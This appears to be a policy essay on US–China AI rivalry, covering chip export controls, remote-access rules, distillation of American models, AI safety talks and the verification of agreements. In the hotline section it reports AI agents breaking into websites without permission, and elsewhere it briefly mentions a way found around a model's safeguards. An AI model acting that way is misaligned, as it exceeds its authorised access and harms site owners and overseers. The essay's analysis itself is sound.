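The UAE has tied itself to the United States. It appointed an AI minister in 2017, announced an AI university in 2019 and agreed in 2025 to host a joint campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, at the start of 2026. In November it signed the group's declaration, which commits members to protecting sensitive technology from theft and illicit transfer.

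This fits Leicht's advice for a world in which the great powers share their best AI only with trusted partners. In that world, a middle power needs to make itself indispensable and prove that it can stop leaks. A huge data centre helps with the first, and the declaration is a step towards the second. In return, the UAE could get far more computing power than it could have built without American chips.

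By the strict definition, though, the UAE is bandwagoning. Chatham House calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access, and advises countries that make this bet to put the terms in writing and keep watching the risks. The rewards can be uncertain, as Singapore has already seen. Its representatives attended the signing of the declaration in San Francisco on 15 November, and the next day Washington published a rule requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore.

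Europe has kept more independence than the United Arab Emirates but may get less frontier AI, at least for some years. Which of them has chosen better depends largely on whether the United States remains a reliable supplier, which neither can control.

### When insurance provokes or fails

A rival may not believe that a state is only hedging. Medeiros warned in 2005 that if Washington and Beijing both hedged without managing the effects carefully, they could slide into open rivalry. AI makes this harder to avoid because the same chips can support a fallback or an attempt to take the lead. An American official looking at China's plans for 2030 cannot know which one Beijing intends, and Chinese leaders may not have decided.

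Some hedges are less alarming than others. Fixing software flaws and protecting the power grid pose little threat, although the people who find flaws could also exploit them. Submarines that can survive an attack are less threatening than defences that could stop the other side from retaliating. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that both countries combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. A state that followed this advice would spend first on the measures that worry its rival least, but it would have to go beyond them if it also needed compute.

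Slowness is a more serious problem for China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in a single year would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If the most dangerous period in AI comes before then, the domestic chip programme will have contributed little. Nobody knows when or whether that period will come, so a late hedge still has some value. But it makes sense to combine it with faster ones, as China has done by stockpiling memory chips and copying American models.

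A hedge can also fail because the leader's advantage compounds. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability every six months and the follower's every eight. If the follower starts six months behind, the leader's AI is twice as capable at first. After two years, the lag is twelve months and the leader's AI is four times as capable. After four years, the lag is eighteen months and the leader's AI is eight times as capable. Even though the follower has copied steadily, its fallback has become less adequate.

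This would most weaken hedges that work only if a state stays close to its rival, such as fast following and some kinds of cyber defence. Other hedges depend less on relative strength. A hospital that can run without its computers doesn't need to match the attacker's AI, and a few surviving submarines can deter an attack even if the enemy's economy is ten times as large. A state that expects the gap to widen therefore has reason to shift spending towards the second kind while it can still afford both.

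## Does cutting a rival off from chips and models work?

China's chip programme is a hedge against American restrictions. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2026 it extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and, for less than three weeks, to two American AI models. No other government has tried to contain a rival's AI on this scale, and specialists still disagree about how much the policy has slowed China.

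### How a chip shortage slows AI development

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are about AI more than the chip industry itself. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and by 2030 a frontier model could need millions.

A country can get compute by buying finished chips, paying a foreign factory to make chips it has designed, making chips at home with foreign tools, or renting time on chips in another country. American rules now restrict all four routes. The original rule banned exports to China of any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Other rules prevent factories such as TSMC's from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers.

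The restrictions on chipmaking tools started earlier. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) traces them to 2018, when Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost more than $100 million each. Japan and the Netherlands later adopted controls similar to the American ones. CFR reports that, as a result, SMIC can't get beyond the generation of chipmaking technology that Nvidia last used for the A100.

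A shortage of chips limits experiments as well as the size of models, because labs test many ideas on small models before they commit to a large one. The shortage also slows the service users get. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot admitted publicly that the model was extremely slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* concluded that the restrictions had hurt Chinese labs most when they ran their finished models for users.

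The effects of a chip ban take time to appear because companies stockpile before it starts, and the chips they already own keep working for years. The shortage also grows as frontier training runs use more compute. By CFR's figures, the compute used in a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018.

Suppose two countries' largest training runs start at the same size. The leader's grows fourfold each year, while the other country can only double its own. The second country needs two years to match the leader's run from year one, so it is a year late. It needs four years to match the run from year two, so it is two years late. A comparison of their models in the first few months would show almost no difference.

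The restricted country can offset this by using its compute more efficiently. In the example, it would keep up if every year it also halved the compute it needed for a given result. But if it published its methods, the leader could use them too, and having more compute would again give the leader an advantage.

### Four years of rules and reversals

American policy has mostly become stricter since 2022, with several reversals on the way.

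| Date | American measure | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans exports of A100-class chips and many chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covers more chips, including some that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule, and more tools | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announces worldwide licensing of AI chips and some model weights, which the next administration drops in May | Little lasting change |
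| April 2025 | Blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Lets approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The October 2023 rule closed a gap in the first one, which covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with each other. Nvidia had responded to the first rule with the H800, a powerful chip with slower connections. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rule replaced connection speed with performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. Nvidia could legally sell those chips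 to China until late 2023, which weakens the common criticism that R1 proves the controls failed.

The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after that. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff.

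Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held up most of the imports. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, while several large Chinese companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them and did not say why. McGuire, writing for CFR, thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. He thought the alternative was that Chinese officials didn't realise how short of chips their companies were.

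### Renting what you can't buy

Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could still rent them. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to data centres that served Chinese customers. Renting seemed legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. BIS now says a 2023 rule had prohibited the practice all along.

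The rule of 19 November 2026 makes clear that a supplier will need a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4, if an H100 does the work of about three of the older chips OpenAI had then.

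Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule deals with obvious workarounds. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work between them. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving Chinese companies. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to a qualifying American company.

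Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. BIS will decide each case separately, so the rule's full effect depends on decisions it has yet to make.

### Stopping a rival from copying models

Restricting chips achieves less if a Chinese lab can copy, or distil, the models American labs have trained on them. To do this, the lab sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and on the reasoning behind them if that is available.

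On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned that six Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies allegedly got round geographic restrictions through "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests to American models and hide who sent them.

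American labs support the accusation of widespread copying. Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models. The claim that copying is the core of Chinese development is harder to accept, because the agencies did not measure how much it improved any model, and some of their details look doubtful. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two American models came out later that year, and R1 had already been released in January.

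The agencies also said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had only just launched when it went offline on 12 June, and it returned on 1 July, two weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Its answers could have helped Moonshot refine K3, but they can hardly explain most of K3's abilities. Moonshot could also have trained on answers from older Claude and GPT models over a much longer period. The company denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits improvements to its architecture.

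Chan explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing access to models slows labs sooner than losing access to chips. Labs build a model's basic abilities in a long, expensive pretraining run, then refine it for particular tasks in post-training. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, so blocking it quickly slows the smaller updates that labs release between flagships. A chip shortage affects pretraining, so its effects show up later, in the next flagship.

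Blocking distillation already seems to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, attributes part of the delay of Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, to better American safeguards. It also reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. One company's defences therefore achieve little unless its competitors have similar ones. Nobody can block the copying of open-weight models, and the agencies' list includes one of OpenAI's.

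The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. This would make the copied data less useful, but customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that, to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice.

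Concern about misuse, more than competition with China, seems to have prompted the order. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reported that Amazon had found a way around those safeguards and told the government. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

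Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and it lifted the order on 30 June. According to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The White House had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners.

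Unlike a ban on chips, an order of this kind works within hours, because the company runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. But it affects friendly and domestic customers as much as rivals. It would also have done little extra damage to Chinese labs, since American companies already tried to keep them out and the labs were using middlemen to get in.

The November rule removed the only formal export control on model weights, which the government had never enforced. Washington still has the general legal authority to restrict exports, so it could issue a similar order again.

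### What the controls have achieved

The strongest evidence that the controls work comes from chipmaking. AI Frontiers reports that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch had not blocked the sale. SMIC would probably have bought many more, and with state support it might have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The Asia Society estimates that SMIC instead pays 40% to 50% more than TSMC to make comparable chips, and that only about a third as many of them work.

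Huawei's conduct suggests that Chinese factories couldn't meet its needs. Until 2024 it used a shell company to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC in breach of export controls, which was a major failure of enforcement. By comparison, the US Commerce Secretary expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek made the same complaint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Companies that want more chips have a reason to overstate the shortage, but DeepSeek also restricted access to its R1 model in early 2025, apparently because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use it.

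The Reuters report on Moonshot offers the most specific evidence about rented compute. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It reportedly expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign data centres, because China doesn't have enough spare capacity to replace them. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has already scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information.

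If the time between Moonshot's flagship releases doubled, the average American lead over Moonshot would less than double. Suppose each flagship is four months behind the best American model when it appears, as K3 was, and falls another month behind with each month that passes before the next release. Moonshot would be seven months behind on average if it released a flagship every six months, and ten months behind if it released one every twelve.

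Even that may not happen. The forecast comes from an unnamed source and assumes a complete cut-off, but Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs.

Smuggling is the most obvious weakness of the controls. Mint reported that $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in about three months of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that smuggling is hard to stop because the controls depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has passed through a third country, but provide no way to find out. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act to make it harder to divert chips to China.

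Chinese companies have also adapted by making more efficient models and buying more domestic chips. Mint suggests that the shortage also partly explains why they release their models openly, since foreign hosting services with plenty of Nvidia chips can then run the models for them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But spending and patents measure effort, and a company that has to reinvent a machine it used to buy will do more research and may still end up with a worse machine.

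China also doesn't use all the chips it has. AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, many in badly run data centres belonging to state-owned companies. If so, some of the shortage that DeepSeek and Moonshot describe was due to chips being poorly distributed among companies, which Beijing could fix without importing more.

### Why a narrow gap doesn't prove failure

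The most common argument against the controls is that Chinese models are only months behind American ones after four years of restrictions. AI Frontiers used this reasoning in July 2025. It compared China's chip industry with what SMIC might have become without the controls, and found that the controls had a large effect. But it compared Chinese models with American ones on benchmarks, and concluded from the similar scores that the controls had not seriously slowed the Chinese models' development.

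Benchmark scores can't show whether the controls work, because they measure only the actual gap, and the effect of the controls is the difference between that gap and the one there would have been without them. Suppose China is six months behind. If it would otherwise have been two months behind, the controls have added four months to the American lead. If it would have been six months behind anyway, because American companies had more money and started earlier, the controls have added nothing. If the controls have pushed Chinese labs into finding better methods, China might even have been eight months behind without them, in which case they would have shortened the American lead by two months.

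Supporters can misuse this argument too. If they say that every good Chinese model would have been even better with more chips, they make the policy impossible to test. A wide gap between American and Chinese models wouldn't prove that the policy worked either. Beijing is responsible for some of the chip shortage, as the H200s in Hong Kong show, and American labs have started to block distillation at the same time as Washington has restricted rented compute, which makes the effects of the two measures hard to separate.

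The controls have also had gaps for most of their history. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until late 2023, Chinese companies could import high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, and they could rent the best chips abroad until November 2026. The models Chinese labs have released so far are therefore weak evidence of what a strict policy would do. But exceptions, smuggling and changes of government will affect any real policy, so Washington can't assume that future controls will be free of gaps.

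The remote-access rule may be a better test because it should affect some Chinese companies more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres, whereas DeepSeek and Z.AI have been working with Huawei to build systems around Huawei's chips. If access to American chips matters a lot, Moonshot and Alibaba should lose ground to DeepSeek during 2027. Z.AI's case is less clear because one of Reuters' sources expected the rule to delay its next flagship model too.

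Triolo and Chan are both watching to see whether Chinese labs can train leading models on domestic chips. If the labs can, American restrictions will matter less. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes the controls, says the debate has already moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

On present evidence, the controls have badly damaged Chinese chipmaking and made it harder for Chinese companies to serve large numbers of users. They have probably also delayed the best Chinese models, but nobody has reliably estimated by how many months.

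### What China can do in return

A few months' delay may be of little use if the rival can retaliate. China processes about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of them.

The clearest case of retaliation against an export control came that autumn. On 29 September, Washington extended its trade blacklists to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths. They would have covered even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, with special scrutiny for uses in advanced chips. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, at the end of October, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends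 "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the end of the American suspension.

Washington had therefore given up, at least for a time, a control meant to close a loophole in its blacklists. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures against the remote-access rule as well but did not say what they would be, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

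Rare-earth controls have the same long-term weakness as chip controls, because they give other countries a reason to build their own mines and refineries. That takes years, as does building a chip industry in China. Until one side succeeds, each can disrupt the other's factories, so Washington has to consider whether the months a new restriction might add to its AI lead are worth the risk of losing rare-earth supplies.

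## What can talks and reassurance achieve between rivals?

Throughout 2026, the United States has tried containment and engagement together. It published its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, and three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised to cooperate more on AI. The talks have led to a few modest agreements, mostly about how the two governments would communicate if something went wrong.

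### The record of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI while the Chinese protested against American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

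Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to set up an "incident line". The next step was to agree on which dangers mattered most, such as AI agents that nobody can control or hackers who work for no government.

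The two presidents endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that, according to the White House, the governments would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. They scheduled the next session for November. Trump made clear that he would not go much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

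Chinese negotiators wanted the November session to deal with specifics because they had run short of time in September. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary linked to China's state broadcaster, said an incident channel would need rules on which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. The two sides would also need a common definition of a major risk. Bessent's plans overlapped only partly with this list. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models as well as a direct channel for alerts.

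It is unclear whether that session took place. The Taiwanese news site udn reported that the governments had set it for 27 November, and on 24 November an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as upcoming. News coverage in English and Chinese up to 5 December gives no sign of a meeting or a result. The governments may have met quietly or postponed the session.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more cautious. It said that AI should stay under human control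 but mentioned no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out.

Ordinary military contacts have advanced further. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between the two countries' forces. However, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

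### What a hotline could do

An incident channel could help a government convince its rival that a break-in by an AI agent was not a deliberate attack. In 2026, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into websites without permission, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing would persuade the other that a similar break-in at an important facility was unintended.

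A phone call alone might not convince a rival that an attack by AI agents was an accident, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The caller would need to offer something an attacker would not, such as shutting down the agents at once, handing over records of their actions or helping to repair the damage. Those records could reveal how the company's systems work, so officials would have to decide in advance what they were willing to share. They would also need to act quickly, because an agent can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to arrange a call with an interpreter.

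The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that much depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who staffs each end of the line. A stolen model, a hacked power grid and a market crash would each need different experts. The line also helps only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

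A working communication channel could still prevent a war that neither government wanted. It can do much less about a war that one government chooses because it fears what its rival will do with a large lead in AI. To reduce that fear, the leading state would have to make believable promises about how it will use its lead.

### Why a leader's promises are hard to believe

On 1 December, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime. He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. Chinese officials may believe him, but they can infer little from his statement about what a later administration would do with far more powerful AI.

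Patell and Guest divide this difficulty into two problems, both of which worsen the commitment problem. The power-shift problem is that a state's behaviour today may be a poor guide to how it would behave with much more power and far fewer constraints. Penalties that look large now could also become trivial. If a broken promise would cost the United States 1% of its current national income, and AI then made its economy ten times as large, the same sum would be only 0.1% of its income.

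The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Elections and appointments bring in new people, and the same people may want different things once they have the means to dominate everyone else. Trump, who has about two years left in office, assured Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

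States usually try to make promises credible through costly signals, actions whose downsides would deter a state with bad intentions. Patell and Guest use a standard division of these signals into four kinds. The first example in the table is theirs, and the other three come from *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), which applied the same division to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | AI example |
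|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Vowing publicly to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Building large facilities to test AI systems |
| Instalment costs | Over time, after making the commitment | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres year after year |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but its later actions can offset them | Investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

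Spending money to show good intentions works badly when the possible prize is enormous. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any American government. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to reassure China. An aggressive government that expected to gain another 50 by dominating its rivals later would pay up to 60, because it needs to avoid a war until it is strong enough. The aggressive government would therefore match anything the restrained one was willing to spend, and Chinese leaders could not tell them apart.

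A penalty for breaking the promise could work even on the aggressive government if it were larger than 50, but such a penalty would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other states normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from them.

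Patell and Guest consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. One measure they list is hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. If it worked, and if the US government couldn't remove it or build new data centres without it, Chinese leaders would have less need to guess what a future president might want.

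Some of their other proposals could begin sooner. AI companies could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the published documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could change the rules on who may order military action. A foreign government would reasonably worry that secret versions of the models followed different rules, and a later Congress could reverse the law. But several such measures together would be harder to undo than a statement by one official. More ambitious ideas, such as holding something in escrow or making systems degrade automatically, depend partly on technology that doesn't exist.

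### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very difficult if everyone knew for certain that the United States alone was about to obtain powerful new capabilities, though it might be possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. It is more feasible when rivals have a realistic amount of doubt.

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40% chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage. If it can, they see a 50% chance that the United States will get that advantage, and if it does, a 50% chance that it would use it to destroy their state. They therefore face a 10% risk of being destroyed this way. If they would consider a preventive war only when that risk is above 6%, Washington has to lower their estimate of the chance that it would use the advantage to destroy them from 50% to 30%. If they were certain that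 the United States would gain the advantage, Washington would have to lower that estimate to 6%.

Rivals might also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise would have to last only until they caught up. China's leaders, for example, might accept a few years of imperfect reassurance while their own chip programme advanced.

Uncertainty doesn't always make conflict less likely, though. A government that knows little about American laboratories could overestimate their progress as easily as underestimate it. A rival also weighs reassurance against everything else it hears. When Trump boasts of a lead of a year or more and promises to keep it, he raises the second figure in the example while Colby tries to lower the third.

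### Why military AI is hard to inspect

Rivals need to rely less on promises if each can check what the other is doing. But the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors who saw enough to catch cheating would also see too many military secrets. Their argument builds on their theory in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the civilian economy.

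Battleships were easy to limit because they were easy to tell apart from merchant ships. The great powers capped their fleets by treaty in 1922 without sending inspectors aboard. Chemical weapons are harder to limit because a factory that makes pesticides might also make nerve agents, so inspectors have to go inside. But most of what they find in an ordinary chemical plant is commercial, so governments can tolerate the visits.

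Rivals would struggle to check each other's military use of AI, because the same chips and much the same model can serve a bank, a hospital or a military headquarters that picks targets. To find out how an army uses AI, inspectors would have to look at its targeting software, its data and its links to weapons. An enemy could use that knowledge to fool the software or attack it.

For this reason, the understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen would be very hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also haven't said whether an officer may approve a whole operation or must approve each strike. Records might show that an officer approved 200 targets, but if the approvals took ten minutes, the officer had an average of three seconds for each.

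Some promises don't need inspectors because both sides want to keep them. Neither president wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But armed forces also want to act faster than their enemies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to do this. He supports the understanding but thinks that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

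### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of states and firms. Members of a cartel cooperate to control the supply of something, which usually requires less inspection of one another's armed forces than an arms treaty does. The United States and the Soviet Union set a loose precedent in the 1970s when they agreed with other nuclear exporters to limit what they would sell, despite being enemies in most other matters.

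AI has some of the features that help a cartel work. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and even fewer can make the best chips or the machines that produce them. A cartel's members would share an interest in keeping dangerous systems from terrorists and criminals, one of the few subjects Bessent and He already wanted to discuss.

Joining a cartel would require China to give up a great deal, however, because its companies compete abroad largely by releasing open-weight models. A cartel would also need China as a member, but American chip policy aims to exclude it. Each government's public position suggests it would not favor a cartel. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

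A cartel would also do little to reduce its members' fear of each other. The United States and China could both keep powerful AI from everyone else and still race each other to build a decisive advantage.

### Checking the chips

Some researchers think governments could avoid exposing military secrets by checking only how much compute a country uses to train AI models, not how its army uses the models. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are easier to find and count than software.

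*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one way to check a chip owner's record of its training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would later give the record to inspectors, who would examine a random sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints matched it. Governments would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

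Checking a random sample of chips could be quite effective at detecting forbidden training runs. If such a run used 1% of a country's declared chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part, assuming the chip's record was intact. They would not need to visit every building or examine the model.

Undeclared chips are the larger danger. If inspectors missed 2% of the roughly 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, China would have about 30,000 chips outside the system, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Those chips couldn't support today's largest training runs, but better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. An agreement's limits would therefore become less effective unless they were lowered over time.

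Each country would also have to trust the checking equipment. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Beijing is unlikely to welcome American chips that openly contain them. The two governments might have to design the equipment together, or attach separate monitors to the chips that both could take apart.

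*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. They include security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Using several at once would make cheating harder, because an engineer might still report a government that had bypassed the chips' security features. But many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

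Even perfect hardware checks would address only part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection. They could show that a country had not trained a model above an agreed size, but not that its army had kept an existing model out of its missile systems. Hardware checks may therefore offer a way to slow the development of new capabilities, but limits on military use would remain in the dead zone. A treaty limiting training would also have to restrict American companies, which Trump has refused to slow down.

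### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr's proposed mix of mutual restraint, assurances and resilience requires less certainty, because its parts can support one another. If a country's power grid, hospitals and nuclear forces could withstand a rival with a one-year lead, inspectors would have a year to discover that the rival had broken an agreement. A country that couldn't withstand even a one-month lead would need almost perfect inspection, which nobody can offer.

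Restraint by both sides may also be easier to defend to a domestic audience than the American restraint that Patell and Guest examine. China could offer not to steal American models or attack data centres, or it could offer to withhold the weights of models that would help terrorists. The United States could promise not to use AI to threaten China's nuclear forces. Each government could then point to what it had received in return for its concessions, and could withdraw them if the other cheated.

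Unlike assurances and restraint, resilience is something a country can provide for itself, so it keeps its value if talks fail. Assurances are worth much less if the other government stops believing them, and restraint could leave a country behind if its rival secretly kept going. This favours starting on resilience early and making larger concessions only as each side becomes better able to check on the other.

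### Does engagement help the laggard catch up?

A common objection to talks and reassurance, reflected in Trump's remark about not opening up when you are ahead, is that the leader has more to teach, so any exchange will probably help the country behind. Talks can also give that country time. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing needs to stop the series of new export controls and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. If Washington delayed its restrictions to protect the dialogue, China would have more time to train models on American chips.

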